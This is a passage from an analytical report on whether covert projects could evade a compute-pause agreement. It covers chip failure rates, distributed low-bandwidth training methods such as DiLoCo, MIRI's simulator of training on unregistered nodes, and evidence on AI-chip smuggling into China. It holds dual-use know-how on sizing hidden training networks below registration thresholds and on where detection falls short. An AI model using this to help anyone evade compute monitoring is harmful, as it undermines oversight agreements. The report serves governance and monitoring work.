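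A covert project would not necessarily be stuck with small-model methods. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in under three minutes at 40 per cent utilisation, and the results for large models are extrapolations. Even an unregistered group could benefit from most of what developers already know. It would miss the gains from increasing scale every year, so its progress would probably be slower than the historical rate. Better data could offset some of this slowdown. *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes a large part of recent progress to data, since models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

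Finding new methods is harder than using known ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three improvements that work at any size cut the compute for a small model by a factor of 3.5, while the largest historical advances, worth a factor of ten to 50 or more, needed a lot of compute to discover and confirm. The paper also cites DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that developers can do well with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. But 16 chips would need 20 years to supply 2.8 million chip-hours, and that total excludes the experiments before the final run.

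### How often chips fail

The chips in a large training run depend on one another so closely that a single fault can stop them all until engineers restart the run from the last saved state. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports that Meta's Llama 3 run, which used 16,384 H100s, had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faults in the chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72.

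More recent runs have coped with faults better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a repeated job on about 32,000 chips that spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. Assuming eight chips per server for both, it had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. Failures are still very frequent at large scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every half hour for 100,000 chips. At the same failure rate per chip, a group of 16 chips would be interrupted only about once every four months, so restarts would hardly slow it down.

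Reliability varies widely around these averages. According to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), the failure rate in a cluster of 16,000 A100s varied sevenfold over time. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American academic system, and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity. On Delta, memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip. In the job on 32,000 chips, however, memory caused three times as many interruptions as faulty computing circuits, so failures on one system may be a poor guide to failures on another.

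Permanent losses matter more to a project that cannot buy replacements. If a fraction f of the surviving chips fails each year, the share still working after T years is e^(−fT). Adding up the working time gives the total that each original chip supplies:

chip-years per chip = (1 − e^(−fT)) / f

| Yearly failure rate | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
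| 3% | 1.9 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 33 |
| 9% | 1.8 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 11 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The 9 per cent rate is Tom's Hardware's extrapolation from the 220 chip and memory faults in the Llama 3 run. It is probably too high for permanent losses, since some of those chips presumably worked again after a restart. The same calculation for the job on 32,000 chips gives about 3 per cent.

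For 16 H100s that need five years of full operation to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a 3 per cent annual failure rate extends the run to 5.4 years, and a 9 per cent rate extends it to 6.6 years. At 20 per cent the run never finishes, because the average operating time per chip approaches five years without reaching it. The formula underestimates the delay for such a small group, because one dead chip can disable a whole server if the software needs all eight. A large project can more easily make up for failures by starting with extra chips. If none failed, 10,000 H100s would take four years to match Grok 4's training compute. To finish in the same time, the project would have to start with 11,900 chips at a 9 per cent failure rate and 14,500 at 20 per cent.

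### Whether most chips fail after five years

The Llama 3 record implies a yearly failure rate well below 14 per cent, which is roughly the rate at which half of AI chips would fail within five years. That counts against the claim, sometimes made by people who doubt that long covert runs are feasible, that most chips break in about five years. However, Tom's Hardware reports that an unnamed Google architect put the life of a heavily used data-centre chip at only one to three years.

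The longest detailed record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) describes two main types of failure, both linked to faulty resistors on the circuit boards. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures of these types among 19,319 chips, or 22 per cent. Dividing these by Titan's roughly 125,000 chip-years of service gives a failure rate of about 3.4 per cent a year.

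*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a far higher rate of 30 per cent a year, also based on Titan, and cites an average of 2.8 years before failure. At that rate, almost nine in ten of the original chips would have failed within seven years, which is hard to reconcile with 22 per cent. The average probably leaves out the chips that were still working when Titan closed. The lower figure also has a weakness, because some of the 19,319 chips were replacements that had served only a couple of years.

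Goedecke, a software engineer, has collected more anecdotal evidence that AI chips can last for many years. Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full utilisation, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. But Amazon may have replaced failed chips inside those servers, and both companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable.

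The five-year figure may come from replacement schedules. Supercomputers typically serve five to seven years, according to *Green HPC* (2024). Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip stops being worth running once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. A government with a secret project could keep running its chips past that point. The available records don't support the claim that most chips physically fail by year five, but they don't rule it out for the newest ones. No H100 has been in service for much more than four years, H100s draw far more power than Titan's chips did, and failure rates may rise with age.

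### Why one long run is not a research programme

Even if the chips last, a five-year run gives the owner only one trial. In that time, 16 H100s produce 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for one run of that size, ten of 10²³ or a hundred of 10²². If the owner uses it all on one run, none is left to test the method first, and a mistake discovered in the fourth year wastes four years of computing.

Small trials cannot fully replace large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if a method's benefit changes with scale, researchers have to test it at many scales to learn how. *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that some ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The team behind OpenAI Five made many unsuccessful attempts at surgery in addition to the twenty or so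 that worked. Josephson notes that post-training also often involves many experiments, though on smaller models.

A project could avoid most of this work by copying a published training recipe. A long run would then produce a model of a known kind, possibly one that anyone could download. To go beyond existing models, the project would need compute for research as well as for the final run, and it would have to allow for several failures. A state with 10,000 chips could divide them between research and the final run, but it would have to accept either a smaller final run or more years in which monitors might find the project. A project with 16 chips would have very little compute for either.

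## Experiments and simulations of training across many small sites

A project with too little compute at one site could turn to distributed training. The node counts given earlier don't account for the efficiency lost to slow links between sites, which researchers have measured, at least on a small scale.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company training a model across several of its own data centres and a community of volunteers training one over the internet. A covert project would have a single owner, like the first, but use small sites on ordinary connections, like the second, so evidence from both is relevant, though neither matches it exactly.

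### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how to change every parameter so that the model predicts that data slightly better. This list of changes is called the gradient. When several groups of chips share the work, each group usually holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients before updating their copies, which keeps the copies identical. Chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

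A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so each exchange is large. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Jaime Sevilla, uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 steps to train. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Links between servers in a modern data centre carry at least 400 gigabits a second, thousands of times more.

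### How DiLoCo works

The main way round this is to exchange updates less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training) in 2023, building on older methods in which copies of a model train separately for a while. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure:

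1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps, such as 30 or 100, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second, "outer" update applies the average to the shared model. Every site takes the result as its new starting point and returns to step 2.

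With M sites, shared parameters θ and parameters θₘ at site m, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of all the copies. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. This gave much better models in the original experiments.

Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic a hundredfold. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion parameters to estimate how fast the links must be for the chips to spend half their time computing. Ordinary training needs about 126 gigabits a second, while DiLoCo needs 2 with an exchange every 100 steps and 0.7 with one every 300. Even 0.7 gigabits a second is more than ten times the upload speed of a typical home connection.

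The price is that the copies drift apart while they train alone, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of different sizes on the same amount of data with and without DiLoCo. The table gives the change in loss, a measure of prediction error, compared with ordinary training:

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
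|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, making up for a 1.1 per cent higher loss takes about a quarter more compute, and making up for 3.9 per cent takes more than twice as much. The penalty therefore shrinks quickly as models get larger and grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI, using the same experiments, estimates that going from one copy to eight multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight copies, but extending the trend to 10,000 gives a factor of six, which Sevilla calls a naive estimate.

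### Making each exchange smaller

Streaming DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, made three further changes (summarised by Clark in *Import AI 398*). The sites exchange the model in parts, one after another, which lowers peak traffic. They keep training while the data travels, and they send each number in four bits instead of 32. Together these changes cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training, and models of up to four billion parameters performed about as well as those trained the ordinary way.

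Later methods reduce the data further by leaving out most of the numbers. SparseLoCo, used in the largest public run described below, sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change sent takes 14 bits, two for its value and 12 for its position. Those 14 bits replace 64 full 32-bit numbers, or 2,048 bits, so the data shrinks by a factor of 146. Each site keeps a running total of the changes it has not sent and adds it to later exchanges, which is why so much compression does little harm.

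### The largest public runs

Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a much larger run and compare the two:

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training data | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Sites | Up to 14 | Up to 20 at a time, 16.9 on average |
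| Chips per site | 8 H100s | At least 8 B200s |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Exchange time per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 82% | 94.5% |
| Total FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ |

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives the totals in the last row. The Covenant figures assume that each site could download at 500 megabits a second and upload at 110, speeds a good home connection can reach. The model was seven times larger, yet the sites finished their exchange in about a seventh of the time.

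The 94.5 per cent figure is a share of time, not a measure of how much of the chips' capacity was used. In each round a site processed about 11.8 million tokens, which took about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the site had only the minimum of eight B200s, that is about 22 per cent of what the chips could have done at peak 16-bit speed, well below the 40 per cent assumed in this report's earlier calculations. Slow links explain only a small part of the shortfall.

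Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained in a data centre on almost twice as much data. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and training data has improved since, so a data-centre run with Covenant's data might have done better than either. A distributed run can therefore produce a respectable model, but the comparison does not measure how much distributing the training reduced the model's quality.

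Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the American company Nous Research, did less well. It trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, using nearly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25. Consilience used a different low-communication method, and it is unclear whether the method, the data or something else caused the low score.

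Google has the best links and probably the most experience. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a Google team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. This is stronger evidence that a state or company could train across several data centres than that anyone could train across small sites on home broadband.

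In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not close that gap, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) still described it in May as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. The compute of decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Sevilla does not expect that to happen this decade.

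He thinks the reason is that decentralised developers lack chips, not that their links are slow. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the known tricks for coping with slow links, infrequent exchanges and 8-bit numbers. He estimates that adding the others would allow about 64 times as much compute over the same connections, and that overlapping the exchanges with training would multiply that by four, to roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

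The thousandfold gap to frontier training runs is reassuring only if smaller runs are not dangerous. Covenant-72B came much closer to the MIRI draft's limit, using almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft would ban training outright. However, each Covenant site would have had to register under both of the draft's tests, because eight B200s have a combined speed of 18,000 TFLOP/s and 1,440 gigabytes of memory. The INTELLECT-1 sites were about half the size at which registration is required.

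### Limits on adding slow chips

A hundred slow sites cannot always do the work of ten fast ones, partly because training steps have to happen in order, each starting from the result of the last. Charles and colleagues assume that each step takes 20 seconds for a model like DeepSeek-V3, in which case its 235,000 steps would take 54 days. The developer can use extra sites to shorten the run, either by using larger batches, so that fewer steps are needed, or by giving each site a smaller share of the same batch, so that each step is quicker.

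Beyond a certain size, larger batches stop helping because the extra data mostly repeats what the rest already shows. DiLoCo raises that limit, but only slowly as copies are added. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, the best batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the number of copies, so eight times as many copies can use only about twice the batch. Each site then gets a quarter as much data per step and finishes the step sooner. The sites therefore have to exchange updates more often, unless they take more steps between exchanges, which somewhat lowers the model's quality.

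Similar limits apply inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a three-month run cannot efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with present technology, because moving data takes up a growing share of the time. A covert project would use far less compute than that, and a longer run would reduce the speed it needs. A node of sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation needs 37 minutes to process one DeepSeek-V3 batch, so matching DeepSeek-V3's 20-second step would take over a hundred nodes. If the run were spread over two years, each step could take four and a half minutes, and about eight nodes would be fast enough.

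Memory limits the size of the model that small sites can train with DiLoCo, because every site has to hold a full copy of the model and the working data for training it. In Rahman's calculations, a node with 1,280 gigabytes of memory can train a model of at most about 91 billion parameters, so DeepSeek-V3 is far too big. A project can split one copy between several nodes, each holding some of the layers, but the nodes then have to exchange intermediate results within every training step. Pluralis Research, which works on this method, has trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way by compressing those results up to a hundredfold. The method suits larger models better, because computation grows faster than communication as layers get wider.

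Chips of different ages cause another problem. In the original DiLoCo, all the sites wait for the slowest before each exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the wait. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, allows a short grace period for the others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. They tested it with eight groups of chips, half of them of a different type, on a two-billion-parameter model:

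| Rule for merging updates | Share of time doing useful work | Average score on text tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 |
| Merge as soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 |
| Merge after one is ready and a grace period | 100% | 55.3 |

Mixing chips therefore had no measurable drawback, but the slowest groups were only 18 per cent slower than the fastest, plus a further 10 per cent of variation that the researchers added deliberately. The gap between an H100 and a V100 is much larger, with the H100 about eight times as fast. An owner could compensate by putting more of the older chips at a site, up to the point where the memory test applies.

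The same design copes well with breakdowns. In a simulation of failures across 1.2 million chips, a system split into eight separate groups spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that drops faulty chips and carries on. The two approaches produced about equally good models at sizes up to nine billion parameters. Monitors therefore could not count on stopping a run by closing one site.

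### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, chips spend most of their time generating attempts at a task, which is inference. The sites that generate the attempts send back text, which is a small amount of data, and occasionally download a newer version of the model, but they never exchange gradients.

The sites can also work with an old version of the model. Epoch AI describes runs in which the attempts come from a model two to five updates behind the latest one. This helps on slow links because the sites can keep working while they download a new version. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and downloading it at 100 megabits a second takes about 85 minutes. Memory is also less of an obstacle, since the model would fit on a single H100, though long attempts need extra room.

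In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had more than 800 nodes generate attempts at problems and used those attempts to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. No public pretraining run has used nearly as many sites. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training. The successor, INTELLECT-3, was larger, but Prime Intellect ran it in a conventional cluster, so it shows that the method scales but not that it scales over the internet.

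A covert project could skip pretraining by downloading a published model and spending its compute on reinforcement learning. The MIRI draft's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to cover this case. Slow links between sites would make it less difficult to break that limit than to break the limit on pretraining.

### The MIRI simulator

Nobody has trained a large model across dozens or hundreds of sites below the registration threshold, which is the experiment that matters most for a pause. Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate the result. MIRI summarised the work in April 2026, and the full report followed in May.

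The user chooses the type and number of chips, the speed and delay of the links, the size of the model, the length of the run and the DiLoCo settings. Rahman's main scenarios assume a connection of 100 megabits a second and a run of 740 days. The simulator then discounts the raw compute:

useful FLOP = raw FLOP × η × χ

The factor η covers losses from spreading out the work. Having nodes train alone between exchanges reduces efficiency by 2 to 10 per cent, and compression reduces it by about 1 per cent. Averaging many copies of the model is usually the largest loss, leaving 15 to 90 per cent of efficiency. A further penalty applies if several nodes share one copy. The factor χ covers losses from training a model of the wrong size. A given amount of compute has a best model size, and if limited memory forces the project to train a smaller model on far more data, it wastes much of the extra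 compute.

These are the cheapest arrangements that Rahman found with nodes under the draft's original threshold, which counted only speed:

| Compute after η | Nodes | Compute after η and χ | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

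The first row slightly exceeds its target because the project cannot use a fraction of a node. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the cost falls to $13 million with a link speed of 1 gigabit per second and rises to $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, spreading the work across sites costs about three times as much as doing it in one place. Latency has almost no effect.

Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" with unregistered hardware, but the table does not support this. The second-to-last column gives the compute that a single data centre would need to train an equally good model. Even for the $3.8 billion network, this is only 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twenty-fourth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Rahman argues that χ is too harsh for models only moderately smaller than the ideal, since developers often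 choose such models to save on inference. But the model in the last row is far smaller than the ideal, as it trains on about 50 times the ideal amount of data for its size.

There may also not be enough data. Rahman acknowledges that the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of good, fresh text, and estimates that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens. But at six FLOP per parameter per token, the run in the last row would process about 235 trillion tokens, roughly 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used.

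The extrapolation is weaker for larger networks. Rahman fitted the main loss factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B came out after the first version of the analysis, and its results were broadly consistent with it. Its compression worked so well that Rahman raised the default setting from 16-fold to 150-fold. No larger run is available to check the estimates. Under more cautious assumptions about dividing a model among eight nodes, a 2,000-node network loses about half its useful compute.

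The scenario in the first row hardly depends on any of this. It requires two copies of a model slightly larger than Covenant-72B and about three times as much useful compute, with fewer sites than any of the public runs. The claim that a project could pass 10²⁴ FLOP with two unregistered nodes in two years therefore looks solid, if the project can train in 8-bit arithmetic. The claims about 10²⁶ FLOP are closer to guesswork.

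### Why MIRI added a memory test

The original threshold let an evader choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed. A node could stay under the speed limit with 4,000 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as 16 H100s have, and train a model of up to 240 billion parameters. A memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes reduces that maximum to about 91 billion parameters. The project then has to train a model too small for its compute or split each copy across nodes, and both are wasteful.

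MIRI attributes a fivefold rise in nodes to the memory test. This rise is larger than chip counts alone suggest, because the simulator holds the quality of the final model constant. The effect on cost is less clear, since MIRI's April summary gives a near doubling, while the full report gives an increase of roughly 50 per cent for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of nodes is probably more useful to a monitor than the cost, because each node needs a building, a power supply and someone to maintain it.

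At the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the test has almost no effect. The cheapest arrangement for that much compute already uses nodes with exactly 1,280 gigabytes, and 91 billion parameters is close to the best model size for it. The amendment makes larger projects harder but doesn't raise the cost of the smallest violation.

The number of nodes also affects how visible such a project would be. MIRI's summary argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each. All the arrangements in the full report's main results need fewer than 5,000, and multiplying the 34 nodes needed for 10²⁵ FLOP by five gives about 170. A network of 170 nodes would still employ many people who might talk, though a network of two would not.

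### How public networks differ from secret ones

Covenant-72B could recruit contributors openly. It paid them through a blockchain, and at least 70 took part during the run. On average, 24 sites were active at any time and the system used about 17 of them, leaving spares to replace any that dropped out. Even so, participation fell short at one point and the team had to lengthen its training schedule. Later the loss stopped falling, and the team adjusted the outer update to get it falling again. A covert project would have to supply the spare sites itself and solve such problems with a few trusted staff.

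No one tried to find these networks or shut them down. The Covenant sites exchanged updates through commercial cloud storage whose location every participant could see. Their success therefore can't be used to estimate how long a hidden network would last, which depends on purchases, staff and inspections. No public experiment has measured how much hiding the traffic or keeping sites from knowing about each other would slow training or reduce model quality.

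## Observed chip diversion and training on restricted hardware

The closest real case to a compute pause is the American export controls on AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China, where many companies want them enough to break the rules. It tightened the controls in October 2023, and in April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules.

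The controls limit sales to some buyers, but training remains legal. Reselling controlled chips inside China is also legal, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so a buyer there has no need to hide them. Until the American government tightened the rules in November 2026, Chinese companies could also generally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which gave them less reason to smuggle. Enforcement is weak because the responsible American agency has few staff to check on buyers abroad. Under the MIRI draft, a covert project would face inspectors in both countries and would have to hide its chips for as long as it used them. The history of the controls is therefore good evidence of how many chips can go missing, but not of how long anyone could keep them running in secret.

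### The world's stock of AI chips

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that the world's AI chips add up to around 20 million H100-equivalents. That figure compares chips by their 8-bit speed instead of the 16-bit speed used so far, but the ratios between most chips are about the same. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* derives such counts from chip makers' revenue, estimated prices and the few shipment totals that companies disclose. Most of its ranges span about a factor of two.

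Five American companies own most of the stock. The table combines Epoch AI's estimate of their total share with the figures for Google and China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026):

| Owner, end of 2025 | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 46% | 9 million |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% | 1 million |
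| Everyone else | About 24% | 5 million |

A census could cover 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by asking five companies for their records. The last row would be harder to cover because it includes everyone from large cloud companies to small private owners. Smuggled chips were probably first counted in that row, because their sellers recorded a sale to somebody outside China.

Public counts are too rough to reveal a covert project's missing chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an accounting error that had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, which is more than its central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. Governments with serial numbers from the factories could count much more precisely.

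Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so only about a third of it, or between six and seven million H100-equivalents, dates from before that year. Nvidia has disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 (Epoch AI checks its own estimates against both totals). A B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the Blackwells already supplied more compute than the Hoppers.

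Nvidia wound down A100 sales in 2023 as it increased H100 sales. Most of the older compute is therefore in H100s and similar chips, which a covert project would find much easier to use than V100s. The 40,000 H100s needed to match Grok 4's training compute in a year are about 0.6 per cent of the pre-2025 stock. The number of V100s is unknown because Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips starts in 2022. The count also doesn't subtract retired chips, though Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Researchers still use some of them. In Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), more papers cite the A100 than the H100 and H200, while citations of the V100 are falling.

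Older chips' share of total compute is shrinking quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s.

### Estimates of smuggling into China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, collected news reports that together described tens to hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled into China in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. CNAS used such reports and a probabilistic model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled that year, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

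*Diversion and resale* extends the estimate to the end of 2025 and gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways: by adding up the chips that left lawful supply chains, and by estimating how many chips dealers sold inside China.

The first method starts from 12 alleged cases in court documents and news reports, which add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may never have reached China, and some allegations may be false. A simplified version of the calculation, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions for the two largest cases, looks like this:

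| Case | Alleged H100-equivalents | Share assumed to have reached China | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% (range 50–100%) | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% (range 0–100%) | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 28,000 | 100% | 28,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that about 80 per cent of what the reports allege is accurate, which reduces the remaining 190,000 to about 150,000. It then assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all diversion, which raises the estimate to roughly 600,000. This is close to the median of 530,000 from Epoch AI's full simulation.

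The assumed detection rate affects this calculation more than anything else. If investigators had found 80 per cent of all diversion, the total would be 190,000, and if they had found 10 per cent, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI's text gives this range of 10 to 80 per cent, although one of its notes gives 10 to 60. Nobody can work out the true rate from the known cases, because the record leaves out undetected ones. Epoch AI based its central figure partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 per cent, but the rate for chip smuggling may well be different.

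The estimate also depends heavily on two unproven cases. Supermicro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for 90 per cent of the chips allegedly diverted. American prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Supermicro of running a scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. He has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant (Fortune, 2026). The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or elsewhere.

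The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI followed CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Newspaper counts fall within this range of dealers: The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 a month later. Epoch AI then added about a fifth for chips that buyers imported without a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

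The two medians are fairly close, but they are not independent evidence, because the calculations share some cases and rely on much of the same reporting. Epoch AI averaged the two methods' simulated results, which narrows the range and puts the combined lower limit, 290,000, above that of either method alone. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. Other estimates do little to reduce it. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years, but that estimate also started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

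Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. National trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large makes it less likely that only a few thousand chips got through.

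Estimates of China's total compute are less helpful. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents from the amount of work Chinese AI companies do, though its author admits to a lot of guessing. Zakaria got a similar figure, 2.7 million, by adding up shipments, smuggled chips and rented compute. An error of 20 per cent in either figure would be about as large as all the smuggled compute.

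### What detection has meant so far

Investigators often detected smuggling without stopping the chips. *Diversion and resale* points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. Detecting past shipments is enough to estimate how many chips were smuggled, but inspectors under a pause would also need to find out where the chips went, quickly enough to stop the training run. Some investigations take more than a year, which is long enough for a large run to finish.

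Official records can reveal cases that nobody has prosecuted. C4ADS (2026), an investigation by an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, examined six months of government records and counted only the chips explicitly mentioned in them. It concludes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume. The records presumably contain little about buyers careful enough to avoid appearing in them.

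A covert project would probably be harder to spot than these smugglers while it was acquiring chips, because a state buying for itself wouldn't need to advertise. Dealers have to advertise to find customers, which is how reporters found them. But the project would also have to keep the chips secret after they arrived. The smugglers in these cases didn't have to do that for long, because the Chinese buyers could use the chips openly.

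The quantities are far larger than a covert project would need. At 40 per cent utilisation, 660,000 H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training compute in about three weeks if they were all in one place, but they went to many buyers, some of whom bought only a few dozen chips at a time. A single project would have needed 6 per cent of the total to match that compute in a year. The Supermicro case alone allegedly involved more than three times that many, although the number that went to any one user is not public.

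Smugglers mostly chose new chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers and about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, with resale prices that could reach 1.5 to 2 times the original. If a covert project paid double the earlier price of $31,000 per chip, 40,000 H100s would cost about $2.5 billion. The smuggling record contains little evidence that anyone tried to build a large cluster from old chips, perhaps because those who could afford one could also get newer hardware.

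Smuggling also seems to increase when the rules get stricter. According to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was banned. A pause would cut off every legal means of large-scale training, so demand for smuggled chips could rise further, though far fewer new chips might be available to divert. Anyone projecting diversion under a future agreement has to guess at both effects.

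### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

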